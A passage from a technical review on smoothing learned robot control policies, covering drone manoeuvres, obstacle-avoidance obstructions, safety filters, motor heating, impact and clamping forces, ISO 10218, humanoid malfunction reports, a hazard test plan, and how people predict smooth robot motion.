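For a robot arm, a separate emergency stop can bypass the smoothing. That allows gentler motion the rest of the time, as long as something other than the smoothed policy detects the emergency. A flying drone can't simply cut its motors, so its policy must still be able to react sharply.

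### Tasks at the edge of what the machine can do

Some tasks need extreme commands even when nothing goes wrong. In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a drone to fly through a tilted gap of 20 by 60 centimetres. The drone measures 38 by 10 centimetres, so it has to tilt with the gap. When the gap's long side was vertical, the policy drove the roll rate to its limit of 6 radians per second. The drone got through in 27 of 30 attempts at tilts above 60 degrees.

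At that limit, a quarter turn takes at least 0.26 seconds, and at half the rate it takes at least 0.52. A drone on its side has almost no lift. If it is centred in the upright gap, it has 11 centimetres of room below it, and a falling object covers that distance in 0.15 seconds. Smoothing that halved the roll rate would probably make this manoeuvre impossible.

Racing has a similar conflict, because running the motors fully on or fully off is often fastest. Bahnam and colleagues found that their more aggressive networks flew faster laps but were less reliable than the more conservative ones. The slowest network completed 88% of its 43 flights, while the one that won the time trial completed 5 of 7.

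When the task can't bear more smoothing, an engineer may be able to remove the hazard in another way. The time-trial winner crashed twice, both times because of an overloaded accelerometer. Bahnam and colleagues kept the aggressive policy and changed the software to use a model of the drone whenever the sensor reading became implausible. The network completed two of four flights without this correction and all three flights with it. Ferede and colleagues had the same sensor problem earlier and mounted the flight controller on soft gel pads, which absorbed the vibration.

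The same trade-off exists for robots that execute action chunks. *SEAM* (2026) compares ways of joining chunks on ten simulated arm tasks. Temporal ensembling, which averages overlapping predictions, cut jerk at the joins by 84%, but its success rate was only 82.7%. SEAM's lighter smoothing cut jerk by 28% and kept the success rate at 95.7%, about the same as without smoothing.

### Left or right

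Sometimes the best response has to jump between nearby states, however gentle the task. Suppose a vehicle moves towards an obstacle at a constant forward speed, and its policy controls only its sideways speed. If the vehicle starts well to the left or right of the obstacle, it passes on that side.

If the policy is Lipschitz and has no memory, a small shift in the starting position causes only a small shift in where the vehicle is when it reaches the obstacle. As the start moves from left to right, the arrival point moves continuously from one side of the obstacle to the other, so some starting position must lead straight into it. A vehicle that can stop may avoid the crash, but it gets stuck in front of the obstacle.

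A smoother policy makes the dangerous range of starting positions wider. Let K be the policy's Lipschitz constant, here the greatest change in sideways speed per metre of sideways position. Two paths that start a distance δ apart are at most δ · e^(K·t) apart after t seconds. The paths that just reach the two edges of an obstacle of width W must therefore have started at least

W · e^(−K·t)

apart, and every start between them ends in a collision. For an obstacle half a metre wide and one second away, the dangerous range is at least 18 centimetres wide if K is 1, 7 centimetres if K is 2, and 0.9 centimetres if K is 4.

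Ordinary random tests may miss a range that narrow. In a simulator, an engineer can find it by repeated halving. The engineer starts with one position that leads to a pass on the left and one that leads to a pass on the right, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half whose ends still give different results. Ten halvings narrow a gap of one metre to about a millimetre.

Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates the problem with a dog that has to get round a rectangle to reach a cat. At some position, the dog has to make an abrupt choice. More generally, a theorem by Milnor implies that the region from which a continuous, memoryless policy reliably reaches a target can't have a hole in it, such as the one an obstacle makes. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) adds that each round obstacle creates at least one point where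 the machine can come to rest without reaching its target.

One exception is a vehicle that always starts in front of the obstacle and has enough room to pass on the left every time. Always passing on the left can be a continuous rule, and its only drawback is a longer path from some positions. The rule fails when the vehicle may start anywhere around the obstacle.

### The same problem without an obstacle

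Turning to face a given direction has the same difficulty. Near the target direction, the machine must turn in opposite directions depending on which side it is on, so the command changes sign at the target. On a full circle, a continuous command that changes sign once has to change back somewhere else, and at that second point the command is zero and the machine gets stuck. Bhat and Bernstein analysed this obstruction for rotating bodies in 2000. *Dynamic Global Feedback Stabilization* (2024) cites their paper alongside a more general result by Brockett from 1983.

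Sontag explains Brockett's result with a shopping cart, which can roll forwards and turn but can't slide sideways. If the cart points in direction θ, rolls at speed u₁ and turns at rate u₂, its motion is

(u₁ · cos θ, u₁ · sin θ, u₂)

By Brockett's theorem, a continuous, memoryless policy can bring a machine to rest at a target only if the machine can produce every sufficiently small velocity while near the target. The cart fails this condition because it can't move purely sideways when it points almost forwards. Such a velocity would require u₁ · cos θ = 0, and since cos θ is not zero there, u₁ must be zero, which makes the sideways velocity zero as well. A cart directly beside its target has to turn left or right first, and its position gives no reason to prefer either direction.

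A command that also depends on time can overcome the obstruction for machines like the cart and remain continuous. The usual remedy for obstacles is to give the controller memory.

### Remembering the choice

Allowing the policy to jump at the centre line solves the problem only if the sensors are perfect. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a simulated vehicle that chose among five sideways speeds, so its commands could jump freely. When it started off-centre, it passed the obstacle on either side. When it started on the centre line with position errors of up to 0.1, its position readings kept switching sides, so the left and right commands cancelled out and it drove straight into the obstacle.

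Hysteresis prevents this by making a choice persist. A household thermostat works this way when it switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that small fluctuations around 20 have no effect. The method of de Priester and colleagues applies the idea to a learned policy:

1. Train an ordinary policy and find the line where its choice flips.
2. Divide the positions into a left region and a right region, and extend each one across the line so that they overlap.
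3. Train one policy for each region, starting from the original.
4. Store which policy is active, and switch only when the vehicle leaves that policy's region.

With the same noise, the new controller steered past the obstacle from every tested start, including the centre line. The evidence comes only from simulation. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) proves that a related design without learning keeps the vehicle clear of the obstacle and brings it to its target.

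De Priester and colleagues write that the overlap must be wider than the noise. An engineer should count the noise in both directions. If a reading can be wrong by 0.1 either way, two readings from the same place can differ by 0.2, so the overlap should be wider than 0.2.

Hysteresis also makes smoothing easier. Each of the two policies has to learn only one response, so each can be smooth and have its own Lipschitz bound. The command jumps only when the controller switches between them. Engineers should record switches separately in the smoothness log, because a single switch is part of the design but repeated switching means the overlap is too narrow.

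Many learned policies already carry some memory. The outdoor drone in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, for example, uses a network that keeps information from earlier steps. Later in its training, the designers stopped rewarding it for staying near one precomputed path, because passing an obstacle on the other side can be equally good. A policy with memory can learn to stick to the side it chose, but it is not guaranteed to, so it needs the halving test too.

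### Smooth policies that copy demonstrations

Imitation learning gives another reason to avoid too much smoothness. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic policy can drift away from the demonstrations exponentially fast, even if the demonstrator is smooth and the machine settles when left alone. An error of 0.01 that grows by 10% at each step, for example, exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

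The proof uses two possible machines, each with its own demonstrator. The demonstrations don't show which machine the policy is controlling. A smooth policy that copies the demonstrations well will make at least one of the machines unstable, because the corrections that suit one are wrong for the other.

The result covers specially constructed problems, so it doesn't show that smooth imitation usually fails. Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways to avoid this failure, including policies that aren't smooth, action chunks, and randomness that depends on the state. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help, and they let the policy stay simple. In a simulation of one of the constructed problems, sending no commands eventually worked better than any of the learned policies. For an imitation policy, the sweep should therefore include long runs, in which such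 errors have time to grow.

### Safety filters that intervene abruptly

A safety filter is software that checks each command from the policy and changes any that would lead to danger. A common design changes the next command as little as possible, so the policy can keep heading for the boundary of the safe region until the filter has to intervene sharply. Once the danger has passed, the policy heads for the boundary again, and the commands start to chatter.

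Chattering can defeat a safety filter's purpose. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) describes an experiment with a real quadrotor in which a filter was meant to stop the falling drone from hitting the floor. The filter's thrust command switched rapidly between −0.14 and 0.37 times the drone's weight, and this chattering took the drone out of the safe region. The filter's guarantee assumed that the command would be adjusted continuously, but the computer updated it only at intervals.

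Safety filters can intervene more gently if they look further ahead. The filter in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) keeps its corrections small over several future steps instead of only the next one. On a Crazyflie, it reduced chattering by more than a factor of four compared with earlier filters of the same type, while keeping their safety guarantees.

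Smoothing the filter's output is dangerous unless the filter's calculations include the smoothing. Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s can brake at 5 m/s², so the filter starts braking 0.10 metres from a wall. If a later stage limits the jerk to 10 m/s³, the robot needs 0.32 metres to stop and hits the wall. If the filter's model included the jerk limit, the filter would start braking at 0.32 metres, and the stop would be smooth and safe as long as the sensors could detect the wall from that far away.

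## Testing whether smoother control lowers physical risk

Hardware tests give good evidence that smoother commands keep motors cooler, and fair evidence that they prevent some losses of control. There is much less evidence about collisions, and almost none about how hard a robot hits someone.

### Overheating and wear

An electric motor's windings produce heat in proportion to the square of the current, so the currents Mysore and colleagues measured in their drone flights are a rough guide to heating.

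The older learned controller in those flights was Neuroflight, whose designers had tuned its reward heavily for smooth control in simulation. The conventional one was a PID controller, which computes each command from the error, the error's running total and its rate of change. In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) tested another learned controller, RE+AL, on the same drone. Tracking error is the average gap between the rotation rate the pilot requests and the rate the drone delivers.

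| Controller | Average current (A) | Tracking error (degrees per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroflight | 22.87 | 5.19 |
| PID | 8.07 | 5.01 |
| CAPS | 4.86 | 9.28 |
| CAPS, spatial term only | 4.59 | 14.85 |
| RE+AL | 5.86 | 4.20 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. If the current in the windings fell in the same proportion as the average current, resistive heating fell by a factor of about 22. This estimate is rough because the average doesn't show peaks in current, but it is consistent with the team having to limit its Neuroflight flights because the motors overheated.

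This result is less impressive because replacing Neuroflight with the PID controller would have given 82% of the reduction in current, with slightly better tracking. CAPS drew 3.2 amps less than PID on average, but its ten separately trained policies varied by about 2.3 amps, so some of them probably drew nearly as much as PID.

RE+AL drew little more current than CAPS and had the lowest average tracking error of all, so the loss of accuracy isn't inevitable. Its reward is the geometric mean of separate scores for tracking, smoothness and thrust, so accurate tracking can't easily make up for rough commands. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a geometric mean of only 0.46. RE+AL also trained on more realistic pilot commands and received its own last action as an input, so the reward may not be the only reason for these results.

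Low current isn't a sufficient test of lower physical risk. The CAPS policies trained with only the spatial smoothness penalty drew the least current but tracked worst. The comparison with Neuroflight also doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing, because the CAPS policies used a much simpler reward as well as the temporal and spatial penalties.

Mysore and colleagues conclude that CAPS significantly reduced motor wear, but they don't report measuring it. Their conclusion is a reasonable inference from the current and the lack of vibration. Measuring wear would require running the motors for many hours and inspecting the parts before and after.

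For walking robots, the evidence on heat is less direct. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, measured the energy use of a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. Their method, DeCap, used 27% less energy in the lower body than a policy trained with ordinary smoothness rewards. But this kind of measure multiplies torque by joint speed, so it is zero when a robot holds a load still, even though its motors are heating up.

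### Loss of control

Only one of dozens of Neuroflight policies proved controllable on the real drone, while all the CAPS and RE+AL policies were fit to fly. The change of reward again accounts for some of this large difference. Comparing two policies with the same simple reward, one with the CAPS penalties and one without, would show how much the penalties contribute. Mysore and colleagues made this comparison only in simulation, and judged that the policy without penalties would probably not have been fit to fly.

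Smooth policies can still cause unwanted motion. Some RE+AL policies made the drone roll or pitch suddenly when the pilot asked for a large change in yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis. The pilot recovered quickly and didn't consider it a major issue, but there might not have been room to recover near the ground or a person.

*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* tested policies on TOCABI, a 100-kilogram humanoid. The policy without a sensitivity limit made the robot vibrate and fail to walk, while the constrained policies walked but followed speed commands less accurately. Smoothness measured in simulation did not reliably predict how much the real robot would vibrate, so an engineer can't use simulated scores to decide which policy is safe to try first on a machine this heavy.

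The first Lipschitz-constrained policies, trained with a gradient penalty, enabled four humanoids to walk. They also handled smooth, soft and rough ground and recovered from pushes. However, the published hardware measurements cover only the constrained policies, in ten-second runs, so they show that such policies can work but not how much the constraint contributed. In simulation, the penalty cut action jitter from 42 to 3.2 and lowered the return from 28.9 to 26.0. A penalty five times as strong cut jitter to 0.17, but the return dropped to 16.1 and the joints hardly moved.

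Panchal and colleagues come closest to counting a safety outcome. Their method, DeCap, sets separate limits for the upper and lower body on joint speed, acceleration, torque and the rate at which commands change. The arms get much tighter limits than the legs, which have to react quickly to uneven ground. Once a joint reaches 70% of a limit during training, the episode may end early, which forfeits all later reward. The probability of ending early rises as the joint approaches the limit and keeps rising beyond it.

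The DeCap experiments covered carpet, grass, gravel and slopes in both directions, with three trials on each. With DeCap, rotational shaking at the robot's wrist was 18% to 33% lower than with ordinary smoothness rewards. The head shook much less on carpet but hardly less on one of the slopes, and results varied widely between trials.

The robot then carried a 1.2-kilogram load in one hand, which it had never done in training. DeCap completed every run without help, while an operator had to step in to keep the comparison policy stable. Panchal and colleagues don't give the number of runs or interventions. Both policies were trained for smoothness in some way, so the result is better evidence about how to smooth a walking robot's actions than about whether to smooth them.

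### Collision

Smoothing can reduce the risk of collision by stopping oscillation and keeping a machine closer to its intended path, but it can also raise that risk by lengthening the distance the machine needs to stop.

Ahn and colleagues tested how well smoothing keeps a robot arm near its target. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a Franka Research 3, a common laboratory arm. In the reaching task, the arm had to move its hand to a point in free space and stay within 5 or 10 centimetres of it for one second. In the other task, it had to place a cube on a table. The smoothness score shown is for the reaching task.

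| Policy | Smoothness score | Within 10 cm | Within 5 cm | Cube placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 6.10 | 3 of 36 (8.3%) | 1 of 36 (2.8%) | 4 of 10 |
| CAPS | 0.08 | 18 of 36 (50.0%) | 0 of 36 | 6 of 10 |
| CATS | 0.11 | 26 of 36 (72.2%) | 6 of 36 (16.7%) | 5 of 10 |

The plain policy swung around the target and rarely stayed near it. The two smoothed policies did far better at 10 centimetres, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between CATS and CAPS is less certain, at about two standard errors, and Ahn and colleagues ran only one trained policy per method on the real arm. On the cube task, ten trials are too few to tell the three policies apart.

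On the real arm, CAPS moved most smoothly but never met the 5-centimetre standard. Consistently missing the target is itself a hazard to someone working next to the arm, because its hand stops somewhere the planner didn't intend. Tests in simulation did not reveal this problem. In those tests, CAPS met the standard 99.9% of the time, and even the plain policy met it 88.5% of the time.

Ahn and colleagues also added two protections to all three policies so that they could run the plain one safely. Position scaling adjusts the size of the movements the policy commands. Impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring and damper, so it gives way when pushed. Because all the policies had the same protections, the comparison of success rates is fair. But the trial doesn't show whether smoothing alone would have made the arm safe, and Ahn and colleagues didn't report collisions or contact forces.

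### How hard a robot hits

Injury from an impact depends mainly on speed, effective mass, contact area and whether the body part that is hit can move away. Effective mass is the mass the robot seems to have at the point of contact, which is usually less than its total mass because the joints let part of the robot keep moving.

A simple model treats the contact as a spring of stiffness k. A robot of effective mass m_R meets a body part of mass m_H at speed v. The energy that goes into compressing the spring is ½ · μ · v², where

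μ = m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H)

At the peak force F, the spring stores F² / (2k). Setting the two energies equal gives

F = v · √(μ · k)

For an effective mass of 6 kilograms, a body part of 3 kilograms and a stiffness of 30,000 newtons per metre, μ is 2 kilograms and the peak force is 245 newtons for each metre per second of speed. At half a metre per second, the peak is about 122 newtons. Padding that cuts the stiffness to a quarter halves this force. Without padding, if the body part is against a wall and can't move, μ rises to 6 kilograms and the peak to 212 newtons. A force of 122 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres gives a pressure of about 12 newtons per square centimetre, but on a corner of 1 square centimetre the pressure is ten times as high.

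In this model, smoothness affects impact force only by changing speed. The 40 Hz ripple from the comparison of smoothness measures adds at most 0.0004 metres per second, which changes the force by about 0.1 newtons. But if an arm takes velocity commands and follows a ripple of 1 metre per second, the ripple can add 245 newtons.

Smoothing a movement without allowing it more time can raise its top speed. Suppose an arm has to move 1 metre in 1 second. If it speeds up during the first tenth of a second and brakes during the last tenth, its top speed is 1.1 metres per second. The movement with the least total squared jerk has a top speed of 1.9 metres per second, because its gentle start and finish leave less time to cover the middle. In the example, the higher speed raises the worst impact from 272 to 459 newtons. An engineer who smooths a movement should therefore allow it more time or cap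 its speed separately.

The policy can do little once contact begins. In the example, the force peaks about 13 milliseconds after first touch, but a policy that acts 50 times a second chooses a new action only every 20 milliseconds. The robot's speed at first touch therefore matters more than any action the policy chooses afterward.

DeCap's limit on joint speed, 1.5 radians per second for each arm joint, is therefore more relevant to impacts than a smoothness penalty. If only one joint is turning at that speed, a hand half a metre from it moves at 0.75 metres per second. Training only discourages the policy from exceeding the limit, so the motor controller should enforce it too.

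### When someone is trapped

If a robot traps a person against a surface, it may keep pushing after the impact. Many learned controllers send a target angle for each joint, and a simpler controller pulls the joint towards that target like a spring. The force on the person's trapped hand is then roughly the stiffness of the robot's hand multiplied by the distance between the robot's hand and its target position.

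He and Nakamura show how the policy changes that stiffness. Let K_p be the stiffness of the simpler controller at one joint, α the scale of the policy's actions, and J the policy's sensitivity to the joint's angle. If someone pushes the joint by a small angle, the policy moves the target by α · J times that angle. The joint resists with an effective stiffness of

K_eq = K_p · (1 − α · J)

He and Nakamura use α = 0.25. With that value and a K_p of 100 newton-metres per radian, the stiffness is 100 if J is zero. If J is 2, the target moves with the push and the stiffness falls to 50. If J is −2, the target moves against the push and the stiffness rises to 150.

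A less sensitive policy doesn't necessarily make a robot softer. If the policy has no sensitivity, the robot is exactly as stiff as its low-level controller, with stiffness K_p. To make the robot softer than that, the policy has to yield when the robot is pushed. An ordinary Lipschitz bound can keep the stiffness from rising far above K_p, but can't force it lower. He and Nakamura therefore bound the effective stiffness directly, calculating the limit from the stiffness allowed at the hand or at the robot's centre of mass.

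For a single joint, their printed condition limits the stiffness to the square root of the chosen maximum, so the units don't match. A maximum of 100 would limit the stiffness to 10, which is stricter than intended.

Known forces were applied only in simulation. A constant downward force of 40 newtons on a simulated G1's hand gave an estimated stiffness of 400 newtons per metre with a soft setting and 1,000 with a hard one, so the hand sank about 10 centimetres and 4 centimetres respectively. At those stiffnesses, a robot that trapped someone's hand 10 centimetres short of its target would press on it with a steady force of 40 newtons in the soft setting or 100 in the hard one. That difference is useful, but the soft setting was supposed to cap the stiffness at 200 newtons per metre, so the robot was twice as stiff as specified.

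A robot that gives way when pushed is also worse at keeping its balance and position. When a 150-newton force pushed the simulated robot's pelvis for 0.05 seconds, the compliant version swayed further and didn't return to where it had stood.

On the real G1, He and Nakamura hung a 2.5-kilogram weight from the right hand by a rope and dropped it. With their controller, the hand settled in 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.4 for the baseline, and its high-frequency movement had about a tenth of the baseline's energy. When the robot stepped onto soft pads, it had roughly half as much rotational shaking as the baseline. They did not measure the force the robot exerted on a person or a dummy. The baseline was also rougher than usual, because He and Nakamura had removed its penalty on action jitter and cut several related penalties to a tenth.

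Smoother commands don't always produce smoother joint motion. In simulated walking, the compliant policy's action jitter was 23% lower than the baseline's, but its joint-speed jitter was 21% higher.

### What the standards limit

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the third edition of Part 1, published in February. The new Part 2 replaced the 2011 edition in March 2025, and CEN's *Robotics* (2025) is its European version.

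According to The Robot Report, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbs requirements from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. But ISO (2025) still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to Part 2, and ANSI sells it with both 2025 standards in a package titled *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2*. An engineer should start from the 2025 text and check whether a customer or regulator also asks for the older document.

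IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, explains that Part 2 limits both force and pressure for robots that may touch people. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces. IBF also distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it away. Part 1 now sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and maximum speed, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial safety components. A smoothness score measures none of these quantities, so it can't replace a contact test.

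Many of the machines in smoothness research fall outside this standard. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) lists airborne, medical and consumer robots among the exclusions from Part 1, along with service robots in places open to the public. Part 2 also excludes workplaces that the public can enter. A racing drone or a humanoid in someone's home therefore needs a different basis for its limits, although the force measurements would be much the same.

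### Thrashing humanoids

A video that spread in May 2025 shows a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot about 1.8 metres tall, flailing while hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory. According to heise online's *Malfunction*, engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone, and the factory hasn't been identified. Notebookcheck reports that the robot nearly struck two employees.

The cause is unconfirmed, but a plausible explanation is that a tether at the robot's head may have registered as a loss of balance and set off dramatic corrections. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests this as a possibility. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* presents much the same explanation as established, but attributes it to unnamed engineers and experts.

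Dynamic Business reports that the robot in another H1 video from 2025 knocked over equipment before the crane supporting it crashed down. Its handler, Cix Liv, said the team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* notes that nobody has independently verified the clip and that some people suspected a publicity stunt.

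Liv's explanation makes mechanical sense. A walking policy learns to correct its body's tilt by pushing with its feet. When its feet are in the air, pushing doesn't have the usual effect, so the tilt error remains and the policy keeps sending large corrections.

Smoothing might have reduced the thrashing, since Christmann and colleagues saw similar bursts when someone lifted a four-legged robot running an unsmoothed policy. But training rarely includes a robot hanging from a crane, so most smoothing penalties wouldn't cover that case, and even a Lipschitz bound permits a large command when the tilt reading is far from normal. Checking that the feet carry weight before the policy starts, and limiting motor torque and speed independently of the policy, would be more reliable.

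Other incidents probably had little to do with jitter. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) describes a robot that hurt an engineer while copying human movements, but even a smooth kick can injure someone. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) covers several failures during preparations in August 2026, in which robots lost control, hit barriers, broke at the waist or thrashed about. The entry is an AI-generated summary and gives no cause beyond technical failures. Without logs of the commands and sensor readings, nobody can tell which of these failures smoothing would have prevented.

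### A test plan

None of these hardware studies counted collisions or injuries with and without smoothing, and no such count appears to exist. An engineer can get much closer by testing each hazard separately:

| Hazard | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Overheating | Repeat a demanding route until the temperature stops rising | Temperature and current of the hottest motor |
| Wear | Run each policy for the same number of hours on new parts | Gearbox play, bearing vibration and winding resistance |
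| Loss of control | Apply pushes, new loads, sensor dropouts and loss of foot contact | Falls and operator interventions |
| Collision | Move a foam obstacle into the path at short notice | Contacts, and speed at each contact |
| Contact force | Drive the robot into a force-measuring device, free and clamped | Peak force, peak pressure and the force that remains |

The policies should differ only in smoothing. They need the same task reward, the same training time and several training runs each, which the drone comparison with Neuroflight lacked. The test should also include a well-tuned conventional controller, since PID did so well on the drone. The engineer should set the pass limits before the first run. The operator who decides when to intervene shouldn't know which policy is running.

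Protections such as impedance control and speed limits should stay on for every policy tested, configured as they will be in the finished machine. If a policy is safe only because of these protections, the test report should attribute its safety to them. Turning them off to isolate the effect of smoothing is reasonable in simulation, or on hardware with nobody within reach.

A support frame needs the same caution. It protects a walking robot from falls, but it also creates a situation that the policy's training may not have covered, as the H1 videos suggest. People should stay beyond the reach of the robot's arms and legs whenever it hangs from the frame, and the emergency stop should cut motor power without going through the policy.

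Measuring a low collision rate takes many trials. If a robot completes 300 runs without a collision, its true collision rate could still be about 1%. An engineer would need about 2,300 runs of each policy to detect a decrease from 2% to 1% with the usual statistical standards. Harder tests need fewer runs because they cause more collisions. If the foam obstacle appears so late that an unsmoothed policy hits it 20% of the time, about 200 runs of each policy are enough to detect a decrease to 10%, or an increase of similar size if smoothing makes the robot too slow to avoid the obstacle.

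## Testing whether people nearby can predict a smoother machine

Some collisions happen because a person misjudges where a machine is going. If smoother motion made that easier to judge, it would reduce a risk that force and speed limits don't remove. Experiments have found that people work better with robots that start and stop gradually. But many of these experiments measured comfort or reaction time instead of prediction, and several changed the robot's speed or path along with its smoothness.

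### Safety, comfort, predictability and legibility

Feeling safe around a robot means believing it won't cause harm, and feeling comfortable means finding it pleasant or easy to be around. Someone can feel both beside a robot arm and still predict its next move incorrectly.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that concern prediction. Motion is predictable if it matches what an onlooker who knows the goal expects. It is legible if it lets an onlooker work out the goal quickly and confidently.

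These two properties can conflict. Suppose a robot hand starts 40 centimetres from a row of two cups, one 10 centimetres to the left of its centre line and the other 10 centimetres to the right. People expect the hand to go straight to the cup it is reaching for, so a straight path is predictable. But the straight paths to the two cups look much alike early on. A path that first bends away from the other cup is less predictable but reveals the goal sooner.

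Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, put numbers on this. Let C be the cost that the onlooker expects the robot to keep low, such as the length of its path. The predictability score is exp(−C). For legibility, they calculate the probability of each goal from the movement so far. If both goals are equally likely at first and only the cheapest route to each one counts, the probability of a goal G when the hand has reached point Q is proportional to

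exp(C(start to G) − C(Q to G))

A goal becomes more probable as the hand gets closer to it. Suppose the cost is 1 per centimetre and the hand is heading for the right-hand cup. After 10 centimetres of forward movement, a hand on the straight path is 2.5 centimetres right of centre, and the formula gives the correct cup a probability of 83%. If the path bends to 6 centimetres right of centre at that point, the probability is 98%. The bent path is 0.7 centimetres longer, which halves its predictability score.

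Smoothness affects these formulas only through the cost C. If people expect smooth motion, jerky motion has a higher C and is less predictable, but it may reveal the goal just as early.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their formulas on novices, using a moving dot, a two-armed robot and a human. Predictability and legibility conflicted in practice too. A path that strayed too far from the expected one confused people and made them less confident, so the planner limits how far the path can stray. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) describes a later test in which people worked alongside a robot. Predictable and legible motion seemed to improve both task performance and people's trust or comfort there.

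### A slow start gives less early information

The minimum-jerk movement is the smoothest way to get from rest at one point to rest at another, in the sense that its total squared jerk is lowest. After a share τ of its duration, it has covered this share of the distance:

10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵

The table compares it with constant speed and with a trapezoidal profile that speeds up steadily for the first tenth of the time, holds its speed, and slows down steadily for the last tenth.

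| Time elapsed | Minimum jerk | Trapezoidal | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 17% | 20% |
| 33% | 21% | 31% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 79% | 69% | 67% |
| 80% | 94% | 83% | 80% |

After a fifth of the movement time, the straight minimum-jerk paths to the two cups are only 1.2 centimetres apart, and the formula gives the correct cup a probability of 57%. At constant speed, the paths are 4 centimetres apart by then, and the probability is 77%.

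Whether this matters depends on how much time the onlooker needs to move clear. Suppose the reach takes 1.2 seconds. Someone who needs 0.8 seconds has to decide after 0.4 seconds, when the smooth movement has covered 21% of the distance and the constant-speed one 33%. Someone who needs only 0.4 seconds can wait until 0.8 seconds, when the smooth movement has covered 79% and the constant-speed one 67%.

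This calculation uses only the hand's position, but people may also use its speed. A minimum-jerk movement, unlike one at constant speed, is fastest at its midpoint, so anyone familiar with this pattern can estimate the endpoint once the hand begins to slow.

Human movement doesn't always start as slowly as the minimum-jerk formula implies. In *Evaluation of a novel biologically inspired Trajectory Generator in Human-Robot Interaction*, Huber, Radrich and colleagues recorded 16 pairs of people handing over wooden cubes. The giver's hand sped up quickly and slowed down gradually, which gives the receiver early information about the movement and still ends it gently.

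### Naming the target

*Anthropomorphic Design of Human-Robot Interaction in Assembly Cells*, by Kuz, Faber and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to a direct test of early prediction. They showed 29 men a simulated factory robot placing an object on one of 20 fields and asked them to click the target field as early as they could. The robot followed recorded paths of a human hand, either with the human's speed profile or at constant speed.

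The men answered after 1.63 seconds on average with the human profile and after 2.04 seconds with constant speed. Their success rate was also higher with the human profile, at 70% compared with 46%. Much of that gap comes from constant-speed trials in which the men gave no answer in time. These rates are calculated from the split of correct answers between the two profiles, which Kuz and colleagues report.

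This is good evidence that the speed profile alone can affect how well people predict a target, but Kuz and colleagues don't say whether both versions of a movement took equally long. If the human version was a fifth shorter, that could explain the difference in answering times. The result also concerns a recorded human profile, so it doesn't show that a minimum-jerk movement or a smoothed policy would do as well.

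### Handing over an object

Handover experiments measure how soon a person reaches for an object a robot offers. In Huber, Rickert and colleagues' *Human-Robot Interaction in Handing-Over Tasks* (2008), a humanoid robot handed six cubes to each of 12 students, and the analysis included eight of the students. Reaction time averaged 0.39 seconds with minimum-jerk motion and 0.50 seconds with trapezoidal motion. The students also felt safer with minimum-jerk motion, though they didn't find it more human-like.

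The two motions differed in more than smoothness. With the minimum-jerk profile, the robot's hand moved in a straight line and reached a top speed of 0.97 metres per second. The trapezoidal profile applied to the joints, so the hand followed a curve, and it reached 1.46 metres per second. This profile also made the arm shake. Reaction time was the interval between the robot's peak speed and the person's, so a change in when the robot's speed peaked could alter the result even if people started moving at the same moment.

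*Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction* (Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by timing from the start of the robot's delivery. Times were still 0.14 seconds shorter with minimum-jerk motion, both on the humanoid (0.47 against 0.61 seconds) and on an industrial arm (0.71 against 0.85). Some of the humanoid results had been published before, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

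The curved path may explain much of this gap. In a simulation by Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues, the receiver starts to reach once the handover point is clear enough. Trapezoidal motion delayed the receiver because its endpoint was harder to estimate. A curved path can also make the endpoint harder to estimate, even if the hand follows it smoothly.

The location of the handover affected receivers' reaction time about twice as much as the robot's motion profile did. When a human giver offered the cubes 20 centimetres to one side of the usual place, the average reaction time rose from 0.23 to 0.53 seconds.

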